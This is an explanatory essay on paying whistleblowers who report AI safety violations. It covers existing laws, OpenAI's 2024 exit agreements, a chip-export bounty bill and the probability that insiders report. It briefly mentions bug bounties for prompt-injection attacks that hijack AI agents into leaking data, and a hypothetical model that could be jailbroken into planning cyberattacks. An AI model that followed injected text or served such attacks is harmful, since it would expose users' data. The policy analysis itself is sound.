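# Whistleblower bounties for AI safety violations: reward design and the chance that someone reports

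## What a whistleblower bounty is and why it is proposed for AI companies

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing, usually by an employer, to someone who can act on it. A whistleblower bounty (or award) is money promised in advance to a person whose report leads to confirmation of a violation. Governments have long paid bounties for reports of fraud, and some researchers now propose them for reports about the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. They argue that only staff will know of some safety breaches at these companies, and that staff with a great deal to lose may need more than a promise of protection before they speak. No law appears to pay people specifically for reporting AI safety violations. The literature is also small. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, knew of only one other paper devoted to designing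 whistleblower policy for AI.

### Three ways to pay, and one thing that is different

In a government programme, an agency receives reports, investigates them and pays the person who reported a share of what it collects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices derivatives, both pay 10–30% of the sanction (the fine or other penalty the violator must pay). According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012.

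In a qui tam lawsuit, a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of any money recovered. The US False Claims Act allows these suits against companies that have defrauded the government, and Beri and Baker put the whistleblower's share at 15–25%. The whistleblower does not have to wait for an agency to open a case. But the Act covers fraud involving government money, so it would probably apply to a skipped safety test only if the company had also deceived a government customer, for instance by certifying that it had run the test.

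A company or private funder can also offer a bounty. In 2024 simeon_c, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggested that funders of AI safety work pay Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had put his OpenAI equity at risk by refusing the company's exit terms. The payment would reward him and encourage others to refuse. However, a payment made after the fact works as a bounty only if the next person can count on getting one too. Another commenter doubted that people could, since former employees might never hear of such an offer, and thought a lawsuit against the exit terms could do more for all of them. Without waiting for legislation, a private funder could pay for reports that a company had ignored its own published safety policy. But it could not demand documents, which would make violations much harder to confirm, and it could not impose fines.

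Bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for finding flaws in a product, are different from all of these. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. It accepts reports of attacks in which hostile text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private data, provided that the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of weaknesses that expose OpenAI's proprietary information and of ways around its account controls. Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) are out of scope, although OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also have AI bug bounties, and *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, notes that such programmes often exclude content problems and misuse.

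An outsider can find most of these flaws by using the product. An employee who knows that managers cut a safety test short, or published a false account of the result, has no such flaw to submit. The company whose conduct is in question would also judge any submission, and although companies generally want to hear about bugs, they may not want anyone to learn about this kind of conduct.

### What outsiders cannot see

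In a hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold, a company trains a model that beats its rivals on many benchmarks. A routine internal evaluation then shows that, with a bit of jailbreaking, the model can plan and execute cyberattacks that the evaluators expect would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. Outside users may well discover that the safeguards are weak, but only someone who has seen the results can show that the company knew.

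The gap is wider for models that a company uses itself and has not released. Outsiders can learn about a released model from customers' complaints and researchers' tests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that companies already ran systems internally, sometimes for a long time before release, and might have commercial reasons never to release their most advanced ones. The problem may grow. Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model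 internal does not make it safe.

Disclosure rules could close part of the gap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends high-level or redacted summaries for the public and fuller details for regulators through secure channels. But the company writes its own disclosures, and regulators need a way to find out when one is false. This is the main reason Beri and Baker call whistleblower programmes a force multiplier. The programmes raise the chance that someone discovers a breach of standards set by other rules. Beri and Baker have in mind domestic AI regulation, export controls on AI chips, and any future international agreement, which a country might otherwise break if it expected not to be caught.

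Some whistleblowers come from outside the organisation they report. At least 90% of those in Beri and Baker's sample worked for the organisation, but Beri and Baker also cite an SEC figure of 62%, which leaves a large minority of outsiders. AI companies also rely on outside testers, some of them unpaid academics. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the company controls these testers' access and can revoke it. Here, "insider" means an employee, former employee or contractor who learns of a violation through their work, so a scheme's rules would need to mention unpaid testers separately.

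### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

AI whistleblowing became a political subject in May and June 2024. OpenAI, which pays its staff partly in equity, had been asking departing employees to sign an exit agreement. According to the original report by Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

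Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and wrote that he had not known of the threat to claw back equity. Documents leaked to Vox then suggested that he had. Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. That same week, according to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the agreement. The company also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban applied to both sides.

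Kokotajlo had refused to sign before OpenAI changed course. He had joined the company in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) estimates that he had about $2 million in equity at stake, and he wrote in the LessWrong thread that this was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing to sign preserved his ability to criticise the company, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. After OpenAI changed course, he kept the equity as well.

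Kokotajlo's story shows how much money a company can make someone risk by speaking. It supports bounties less than it seems to, because he had not reported a violation, and there was no breach for an agency to confirm and no fine for him to share. More recently, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what competition would lead it to do. A bounty for confirmed violations would have paid neither man. A rule against taking back equity, which is a form of protection, would have helped Kokotajlo.

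On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including every signatory who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did little to help them because it covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

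The signatories asked the companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and to withhold no vested equity in response to such criticism;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay safe;
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

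They did not ask for money. TIME reported that OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google DeepMind did not comment publicly.

### The insider's decision

In a simple model, an insider reports if the moral value of reporting plus the expected award outweighs the expected harm from retaliation, the loss of pay and equity, and the social consequences of turning on colleagues. The expected award is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of ever receiving it. Few people would do this arithmetic, but separating the terms helps because different policies affect different ones.

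Beri and Baker's 30 cases give a rough idea of how often each consideration comes up. They drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and recorded 58 fields of information on each from interviews and press reports. The figures below include ranges because the record was unclear in some cases.

| Consideration | Share of the 30 cases |
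|---|---|
| Moral motive, at least in part | at least 87% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Social cost was a deterrent | 47–77% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |

The low figure for money is weak evidence about whether money works, since only four of the 30 used a legal route that could have paid them. A bigger problem, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that everyone in the sample reported, and most became well known for it. The sample shows that the harms of reporting are real and common, but not how many people kept quiet when facing the same risks, and those are the people a bounty would have to persuade. The last row matters for designing a scheme because an insider who expects the authorities to ignore a report will discount both the good it might do and the award.

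Employees of AI companies probably have more to lose by reporting than most whistleblowers do. Their equity is hard to sell, and they often depend on sales that the company arranges, which Sayidali and colleagues argue gives it unusual leverage. Beri and Baker add that the careers are lucrative and the field is tight-knit. Their evidence for the second point is thin (an essayist's remarks about San Francisco gossip), but a researcher who reports one leading developer could plausibly worry that the others would not hire them.

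Whistleblower protection reduces what people stand to lose by reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines it as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report wrongdoing, and the main AI whistleblower bills in the US Congress take this approach. It costs companies little because, as Bullock and Arnold observe, an employer complies simply by not retaliating. Sayidali and colleagues object that the bills help only after someone has spoken, and do nothing for a researcher who is still deciding and fears a ruinous lawsuit. Employees who do not know that a secrecy agreement is unenforceable will also tend to obey it. Legal protection also cannot restore friendships that a whistleblower loses by reporting.

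Even with perfect protection from retaliation, an insider who felt no strong duty to report, or who doubted that a report would change anything, would have little reason to go to the trouble. A bounty adds a reason, so it can persuade people whom conscience alone does not move. But retaliation can begin the day after a report, while the award is paid only after someone has confirmed the violation. The two measures therefore support each other, since the award does not have to cover losses that protection prevents. Beri and Baker recommend both, with a share above the SEC's 10–30% for AI unless the fines are large enough to make up the difference. They accept that payment may attract false reports and crowd out moral motives, but they judge the benefits greater. They describe the experimental evidence on crowding out as conflicting.

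The designer of a bounty scheme must first define its covered violations, the acts for which it will pay. This is awkward in AI because a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law. The designer must then consider the claim probability, the chance that at least one of the people who know of a violation will come forward under the scheme's rules. This depends on how many people know and on what each expects the others to do. The designer also needs to judge how far the record of rewards in other industries applies to AI, how large the award should be, where the money will come from if the violator pays no fine, and whether insiders must report inside the company before going to a regulator. The rules must also deal with claims that are false, late, or dropped because the company paid the claimant to stay silent. Finally, the designer has to decide in advance what would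 count as success, because a year without claims could mean that everyone complied or that nobody dared to report.

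## Choosing which AI violations a bounty can pay for

Most award programmes pay a share of a fine. An insider therefore collects only if the company has broken a rule, an authority has collected money for the breach, and a law lets that authority pass some of the money on. California and the European Union now have safety rules for developers of advanced AI, backed by fines, but none of those rules gives a share of the fine to the person who reported the violation. An insider can earn an award only when the safety failure is also another kind of violation, usually fraud against investors or the government.

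Suppose a large company's published safety framework promises to test whether each new frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time) could help someone make a biological weapon. The company's managers are behind schedule, so they release the next model without running the test. No harm follows, at least at first. An engineer who worked on the release knows that the test never happened.

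### The laws an insider could use now

| Law | What an insider can report | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Breach of the company's own safety framework, false statements about catastrophic risk, unreported incidents | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | No |
| Labor Code 1102.5 (California) | Violation of any law or regulation | $10,000 per violation, for retaliation only | Labor Commissioner, or the employee in court | Only as a remedy for retaliation |
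| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act | Missing evaluations, unmanaged systemic risks, unreported serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | No |
| US securities law | Misleading investors | No single cap | SEC | Yes, 10–30% if sanctions exceed $1 million |

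California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false statements about that risk. The company in the example has broken its own framework, so the attorney general could sue for a penalty. Nobody else can, which rules out a qui tam action, and the engineer would get no share of the penalty.

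SB 53 also leaves out some serious risks. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, summarise its definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. They object that the law counts such a risk only if it arises in certain listed ways. LawAI's guide for lawmakers, *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, gives an example of a risk this excludes, written when SB 53 was still a bill with a higher casualty threshold. In the example, a company's tests show that a model gives extremely effective help with conventional explosives and terrorist attacks, and the company publishes false results. An employee who reported this would probably have had no protection under the bill, because conventional explosives were not on its list. They are not on the enacted list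 either.

The same guide ranks Labor Code 1102.5 as the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies, most of which have their headquarters in California. The section bars retaliation against employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, whether to the government or inside the company. It helps the engineer more than SB 53's whistleblower section, which covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 made it illegal for a company to violate its framework, so section 1102.5 should now protect any employee who reports such a violation. Its $10,000 penalty goes to the employee, but only if the employer retaliates, so a report alone earns nothing.

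New York's RAISE Act will give a bounty designer little to use, and it offers no award. The legislature passed it with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed when she signed it in December 2025 cut those limits to $1 million and $3 million and brought the text close to SB 53. New York's general labour law does protect employees who report a danger to public health or safety, a standard that Ganz and Koch prefer to a list of pathways.

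The EU AI Act fits the example most directly. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, whatever their own frameworks promise. A company that released such a model with no test for biological weapons would probably be in breach, and the Commission has been able to impose large fines on developers since August 2026. The AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the world's first specialised in AI. The EU's general whistleblowing directive requires acknowledgement of a report within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. Of the parts a bounty scheme needs, the EU lacks only a payment to the reporter.

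The SEC does pay, but the engineer would have to show that the company misled investors. The engineer might qualify if the company, while raising money, falsely told investors it had tested the model, and if that statement was important enough to affect their decisions. A case would be much harder to pursue if the company skipped the test and told investors nothing about testing. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the SEC charged two investment advisers with "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI, and that both settled. Those cases show that the SEC will police statements about AI, but they are weak evidence of whether it would treat a false statement about safety testing the same way.

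Reporting a secrecy agreement could also earn a bounty. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding someone from communicating with the agency about a possible violation, and Gitau and colleagues note that the SEC need not show that the agreement stopped anyone. LawAI notes that lawyers for OpenAI employees wrote to the SEC in 2024 arguing that the company's agreements broke the agency's rules. If the SEC fined a company more than $1 million over such an agreement, the person who reported it could claim a share, even though a report about the skipped test would earn nothing.

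### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal bill for AI insiders would protect them from retaliation but not pay them for reporting, according to Legal 500. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792, with H.R.3460 as its House companion) in May 2025. It would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would only need to reasonably believe they were right. Those who won a retaliation case would get their job back, with double back pay, interest and legal costs.

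Congress has not passed the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. It was still pending in early November. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, which would regulate frontier AI more broadly, had also not become law by early December.

Adding an award clause to Grassley's bill would not create a working bounty. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, point out that it has no civil penalties. A company that ignored a serious danger would owe the government nothing, so a whistleblower's 30% share would be zero. They propose a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. But they intend it for retaliation, such as firing the engineer, so there would still be no fine for the skipped test.

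They also want Congress to delete the clause about a company's failure to respond appropriately. As drafted, a whistleblower would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. For a law that only protects people, the deletion seems right, because someone who warns of a real danger should not lose protection over a token response. But a bounty needs an act or omission that the company can be held responsible for, and a danger alone is neither. A bounty scheme would therefore need something like the clause they want to remove, with a much clearer account of what the company had to do.

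They also criticise the bill for covering only violations of federal law, so a report that a company had broken SB 53 would not count as a report of a violation. The engineer would have to argue that the skipped test was itself a substantial and specific danger. Another criticism is that the bill leaves out people who work for independent evaluation organisations, because their contracts are with those organisations and not with the developer. An evaluator who had agreed to run the test but never received the model could be among the best witnesses that the test was skipped.

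### A bounty for reports of smuggled chips

The closest model for an AI bounty in US legislation deals with exports of advanced AI chips. The United States restricts these exports, especially to China, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the restrictions, often cannot detect violations. Lawfare gives the example of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose breach came to light only after a research firm, TechInsights, found that a Huawei chip appeared to have come from TSMC's factories. By then, millions of chips had reached China. Violations such as skipping a safety test may be even harder to detect because they don't leave a physical object for outsiders to take apart.

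The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report these violations. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026 by unanimous consent, and the text in the Congressional Record (2026) sets out this procedure:

1. A person, who need not be a US citizen, sends original information to the Commerce Department through a secure portal, or anonymously, for instance through a lawyer. To qualify for an award they must submit it under penalty of perjury, and the department may require them to identify themselves.
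2. Within 60 days the department decides whether the report is credible. If it is, the department must open a formal investigation.
3. The department updates the person at least every 90 days, though it can withhold anything that might compromise an investigation, including whether one exists.
4. If the information leads to a fine, the department may pay the person 10–30% of the amount it collects.

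Fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower's information go into an Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The department uses the fund to pay awards and run the programme, and can spend on wider enforcement once it has paid all outstanding awards. At the end of each year, it keeps what it expects to owe whistleblowers and returns the rest to the Treasury. The fund starts empty, so the Bureau would cover early costs from its existing budget.

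Congress has changed some of the promises that would matter most to a potential whistleblower. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), as Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it, included faster updates and a deadline for the investigation. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains a later House version, which Representative Tom Kean filed in June 2026 as a proposed addition to the annual defence bill. All three versions keep the 10–30% share and the 60 days for an initial decision.

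| | As introduced, April 2025 | As the Senate passed it, May 2026 | House version, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | Department may pay | Department may pay | Department must pay if the fine exceeds $1 million |
| Time to finish an investigation | 180 days, unless particularly complex | A reasonable time | A reasonable time |
| Updates to the whistleblower | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | Within 60 days, then every 180 days |

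The House version would make awards much more dependable in large cases. Under the Senate's text, an insider could meet every requirement and still receive nothing, because the department "may" pay but does not have to. The House version would also keep at least $100 million in the fund once enough fines had come in, so that a year with few fines would not empty it. But it guarantees no award when the fine is $1 million or less.

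SB 53 caps penalties at exactly $1 million per violation. If California copied that threshold, a report that exposed one skipped test would fall just short of it, even if a court imposed the maximum penalty. Without the threshold, the award could reach $300,000 at most, which may be too little for someone with millions in equity at stake.

Some of the Senate text's wording would also have to change. The text generally denies awards to people who learned of a violation as employees of an organisation that does compliance work or internal audits for the violator. For AI, this could exclude outside auditors who check whether a developer has followed its framework. They could still qualify 120 days after telling certain people at the company, but a model may have been on the market for months by then. They could also qualify if they reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to stop conduct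 likely to cause "significant financial harm". An AI scheme would need to extend this exception to cover harm to people.

Basing awards only on fines can also leave useful reports unrewarded. The Senate text describes the programme as rewarding information that leads to fines or the forfeiture of property, but it calculates awards only from fines. A tip that let officials seize a shipment of chips without imposing a fine would apparently earn nothing. Similarly, if the engineer reported before the release and a regulator made the company run the test, the report would have done the most good it could, but there might be no fine. A scheme that pays only from fines therefore gives insiders a reason to wait until the violation is complete. An AI scheme should also pay, perhaps a fixed sum, when a report leads a regulator to order a correction.

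The bill's future is uncertain. A House committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page. WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page lists the Senate's bill as held at the desk in the House, which means that the House has received it but not yet acted. The defence bill looked like the quickest way to pass the whistleblower bill, but it was not among the chip measures chosen for that package. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reported in early December that congressional leaders had cleared three for the final version, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The same three, again without the whistleblower bill, had been in line for the Senate's version in July, according to a news item republished in the Office of Senator Jim Banks'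 *Tech* (2026).

### Three possible triggers

An AI safety bounty could pay for reports of a violated statute, of a company violating its own published framework, or of a serious danger whether or not anyone had broken a rule. Whether reporting the skipped test would earn an award depends on which of these the bounty covers.

**Breach of a statute.** The engineer would have a good claim in the EU, which requires the evaluation, and in California, which requires the company to follow its framework. In a place with no such law, the same evidence would not support a claim. Coverage would also depend on the size of the company, since a California developer with revenue of $400 million has no duty under SB 53 to publish a framework or follow it. Tying the bounty to a statute does give the designer an authority that can investigate and impose a fine, and a fairly objective question to settle. A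 company that ran a test should have results, dates and the names of the people who ran it, which a company that did not run it would struggle to produce.

Tying the bounty to violations of a statute also gives the insider more legal protection. LawAI explains that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from liability for disclosing a trade secret if they do so in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer's evidence would probably include test plans and internal messages about an unreleased model, some of which the company could call trade secrets. The engineer could take this evidence to the attorney general if skipping the test was illegal, but the immunity might not apply if skipping it was legal.

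**Breach of the company's own framework.** This trigger covers companies in places without an AI safety law, and it is the only one a private funder could use. The engineer would qualify because the company promised the test and did not run it. However, the trade-secret immunity would not cover sending internal records to a private funder, and the company might also sue the funder. The fact that no test took place is probably not a trade secret, but the records that prove it could easily contain trade secrets.

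The deeper problem is that the company writes the rule. If breaking a promise becomes expensive, a company can make fewer promises, or replace "we will test every new model" with "we will test models where appropriate". The engineer would then have nothing to report. A framework might also exempt models that the company judges no more capable than their predecessors, and any dispute would be about that judgement. California's law has the same weakness because it enforces whatever the company has written and lets the company revise it, provided that it publishes the revision and its reasons. Legislators could prevent much of this by naming the tests that every framework must contain. Without such a minimum, a bounty would most burden the companies that had made the most specific commitments.

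**Serious danger without a breach.** This trigger would cover dangers that break no rule, which answers the complaint in the *Right to Warn* letter, repeated by Sayidali and colleagues, that the risks insiders feared were not yet illegal. But it fits the skipped test poorly, because the engineer knows only that nobody checked whether the model could help make a biological weapon. If the model later passes the test, there was never a specific danger to report, even though the company took an unacceptable risk by skipping it. The engineer's award would therefore depend on the result of the later test.

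The trigger works better when a company runs the test, gets an alarming result and releases the model anyway. If that broke no law, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who told the government. LawAI makes a strong case that the law should. Illinois already protects any employee who, in good faith, discloses an activity that poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety.

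Paying people on this basis is much harder than protecting them. Protection can rest on a reasonable belief, so a whistleblower can turn out to be wrong and still keep their job, but an award requires someone to decide that they were right. Researchers disagree about how much practical help a model gives to an attacker, and an agency would have to settle that disagreement to decide whether to make a large payment. Ganz and Koch already urge agencies that receive AI disclosures to have technical experts available, and a paying scheme would need them even more. There would also be no fine to share, because a company that has broken no rule owes no penalty.

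The most workable scheme would therefore pay for breaches of statute and make the statute cover more. The law would require certain dangerous-capability tests before release, oblige companies to follow their frameworks, and forbid false statements about either. Releasing a model without a required test, inventing a result, and concealing a bad one would then all be violations that documents could prove. Insiders who reported a serious danger without a breach would get full protection, and perhaps a modest fixed award if a regulator acted on their report. A serious drawback is that the largest awards would not go to people who warn about risks legislators have not yet thought of. But the alternative is to promise large sums for being right about a contested forecast, and few insiders could count on collecting them.

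## Estimating the chance of a claim from the number of people who know

A bounty for breaches of statute achieves little if nobody who knows of a breach claims it. The simplest way to estimate the claim probability is to count the people who know, guess how likely each of them is to report, and assume that they decide independently. If each person makes a claim with probability p, each stays silent with probability 1 − p. The chance that all n of them stay silent is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one claim is:

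1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Advocates of AI bounties rely on this formula because it shows that a large group can be likely to produce at least one report even when each member is unlikely to report. An April 2025 post applies it to fine-insured bounties, the economist Robin Hanson's scheme in which the fine goes to whoever proves the offence. In its example, 100 engineers know of a violation. If each has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 63%, and if each has a 3% chance, it is about 95%. The post misprints the formula as 1 − pⁿ, which would make a claim all but certain in both cases, but its numbers are right. The post, which its author drafted with an AI tool, describes the proposal but is not evidence that real engineers would report at either rate.

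The formula gives at least a 95% chance of a claim when n, the number of people who know, is at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). That is 299 people if each has a 1% chance of reporting, or 99 people at 3%. A good approximation is 3 ÷ p, so at 0.1% about 3,000 people would have to know.

### When people do not decide independently

The formula wrongly gives everyone the same p, but this usually matters little. Suppose half of the 100 engineers would never report and the other half each have a 2% chance, so the average is still 1%. The chance of a claim rises from 63.4% to 63.6%. If ten engineers each have a 10% chance and the other 90 would never report, the chance of a claim is 65%.

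For a given average chance of reporting, differences between people always raise the chance of a claim, because one report is enough. In the extreme case, one engineer is certain to report and the other 99 never would, so the average is still 1% but a claim is certain. Who knows can therefore matter more than how many know, and a company with something to hide would try to keep it from that one engineer.

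Influences that act on everyone at once have the opposite effect, and it can be very large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the mood and conditions at the company make reporting thinkable, in which case each engineer has a 5% chance of doing it. Otherwise, nobody reports. Each engineer's average chance is still 1%, but the chance of a claim is now only about 20%. Even having 1,000 engineers would barely raise it, because there would still be an 80% chance that conditions keep all of them from reporting.

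AI companies have several such influences. Staff hold equity in the company, so a scandal before a share sale could cost all of them money. They may feel loyal to the same colleagues and mission. One legal department tells everyone what the secrecy agreements forbid, so if its account is too strict, it misleads them all in the same way. Perhaps most important, staff may share the belief that the violation was justified, for instance because a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead. People who reject that belief are less likely to have joined the company and more likely to have left.

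A shared influence can also encourage reporting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that whistleblowers may be effective because people involved in secret AI projects may fear the danger. This seems plausible, and an alarming test result could change a whole team's minds within a week. But the team members' decisions would still be linked, so the regulator might receive five reports of one violation and no reports of another.

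In the same example, doubling each engineer's chance of reporting when conditions are right, from 5% to 10%, leaves the claim probability at about 20%. Raising the chance that conditions are right from 20% to 60% raises the claim probability to about 60%. A larger award therefore adds little if it only makes people who are already willing to report more eager. It would do much more if it led others to consider reporting for the first time. A public ruling that the company's secrecy agreements cannot stop anyone from going to a regulator might have the same effect. The formula also ignores the effect of people waiting for one another or racing to be first.

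### How long a secret lasts

The chance that someone reports depends on the period it covers. If n people know and each has a constant chance p of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one claim within t years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ. For 100 engineers at 1% a year, this gives 22% after three months, 63% after one year and 95% after three years. The three-month figure may be the most relevant for a skipped safety test, since a claim made a year after the model's release may come too late to prevent harm.

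The yearly chance that a person reports probably falls with time. At least 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report, inside or outside the organisation, within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. If most people who will ever report do so early, someone who has kept quiet for two years is unlikely to report in the third, and the three-year figure of 95% is too high. The sample includes only people who reported, so it can't be used to estimate how much too high the figure is.

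The best-known attempt to estimate p from real cases is Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which argues that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have leaked long ago. Grimes uses the same formula for the yearly chance of at least one leak, φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is the number of people keeping the secret. He then treats leaks as random events that occur at a yearly rate of φ, so the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − exp(−tφ).

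Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets. The contractor Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and solved for the lowest p that fit. The last column below applies his rates to a group of 100.

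| Case | People Grimes counted | Years to exposure | Yearly chance per person | Yearly chance for 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% | 0.04% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% | 0.04% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.02% | 2.4% |

Even the highest of these rates is about 40 times lower than 1% a year. The rates also vary widely between cases. At the PRISM rate, 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% chance of exposure, compared with only 42 people at the FBI rate.

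The rates are low partly because Grimes counted too many people, as he acknowledged. To favour the conspirators, he counted the NSA's entire staff for PRISM. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the size of an institution has little to do with how many people in it could find out. In the FBI case, Grimes counted 500 forensic staff, but only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 instead of 500 raises the yearly chance per person to 0.44%, which would give a group of 100 about a 35% chance of exposure in a year.

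Another bias works in the opposite direction, because all three secrets came out and, as Hagen points out, nobody can count the secrets that never did. Grimes conceded that this might make his estimates too high. He thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it, but there is no way to check whether they did.

Three cases are also very few. In a discussion on the journal's website, Martin Robbins argued that they could not support a general value of p because one estimate was more than 50 times the other two. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a reasonable defence of Grimes's argument, because a low p makes it harder to show that a moon-landing hoax would have failed. But a bounty designer needs a realistic value of p.

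The model had mathematical problems too. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) noticed that if the number of conspirators shrank over time, the chance that the secret had already come out could fall, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*, and his results for groups of constant size did not change. But the formula for constant groups uses φ, the chance of at least one leak in a year, as if it were the average number of leaks. The error is tiny when leaks are very rare, but not in the engineers' example, where Grimes's formula gives a 47% chance of exposure after one year and the direct calculation gives 63%. The direct calculation is better for an AI company.

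Grimes's model also assumes that leaks are independent, so it overlooks the shared influences inside a company. He states this assumption explicitly in a later paper on the pandemic, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), which also treats the process as memoryless.

Finally, Grimes's p covers more than claims, since it includes accidental leaks and disclosures to the press, which would not normally earn an award. Disclosing a problem may also achieve nothing. Whitehurst wrote to his superiors hundreds of times over about five years before the scandal became public. Grimes's figures are a reason to doubt that 1% of the people who know would report each year without a reward, but they can't be used to estimate how much a reward would raise that percentage.

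### Who counts as knowing

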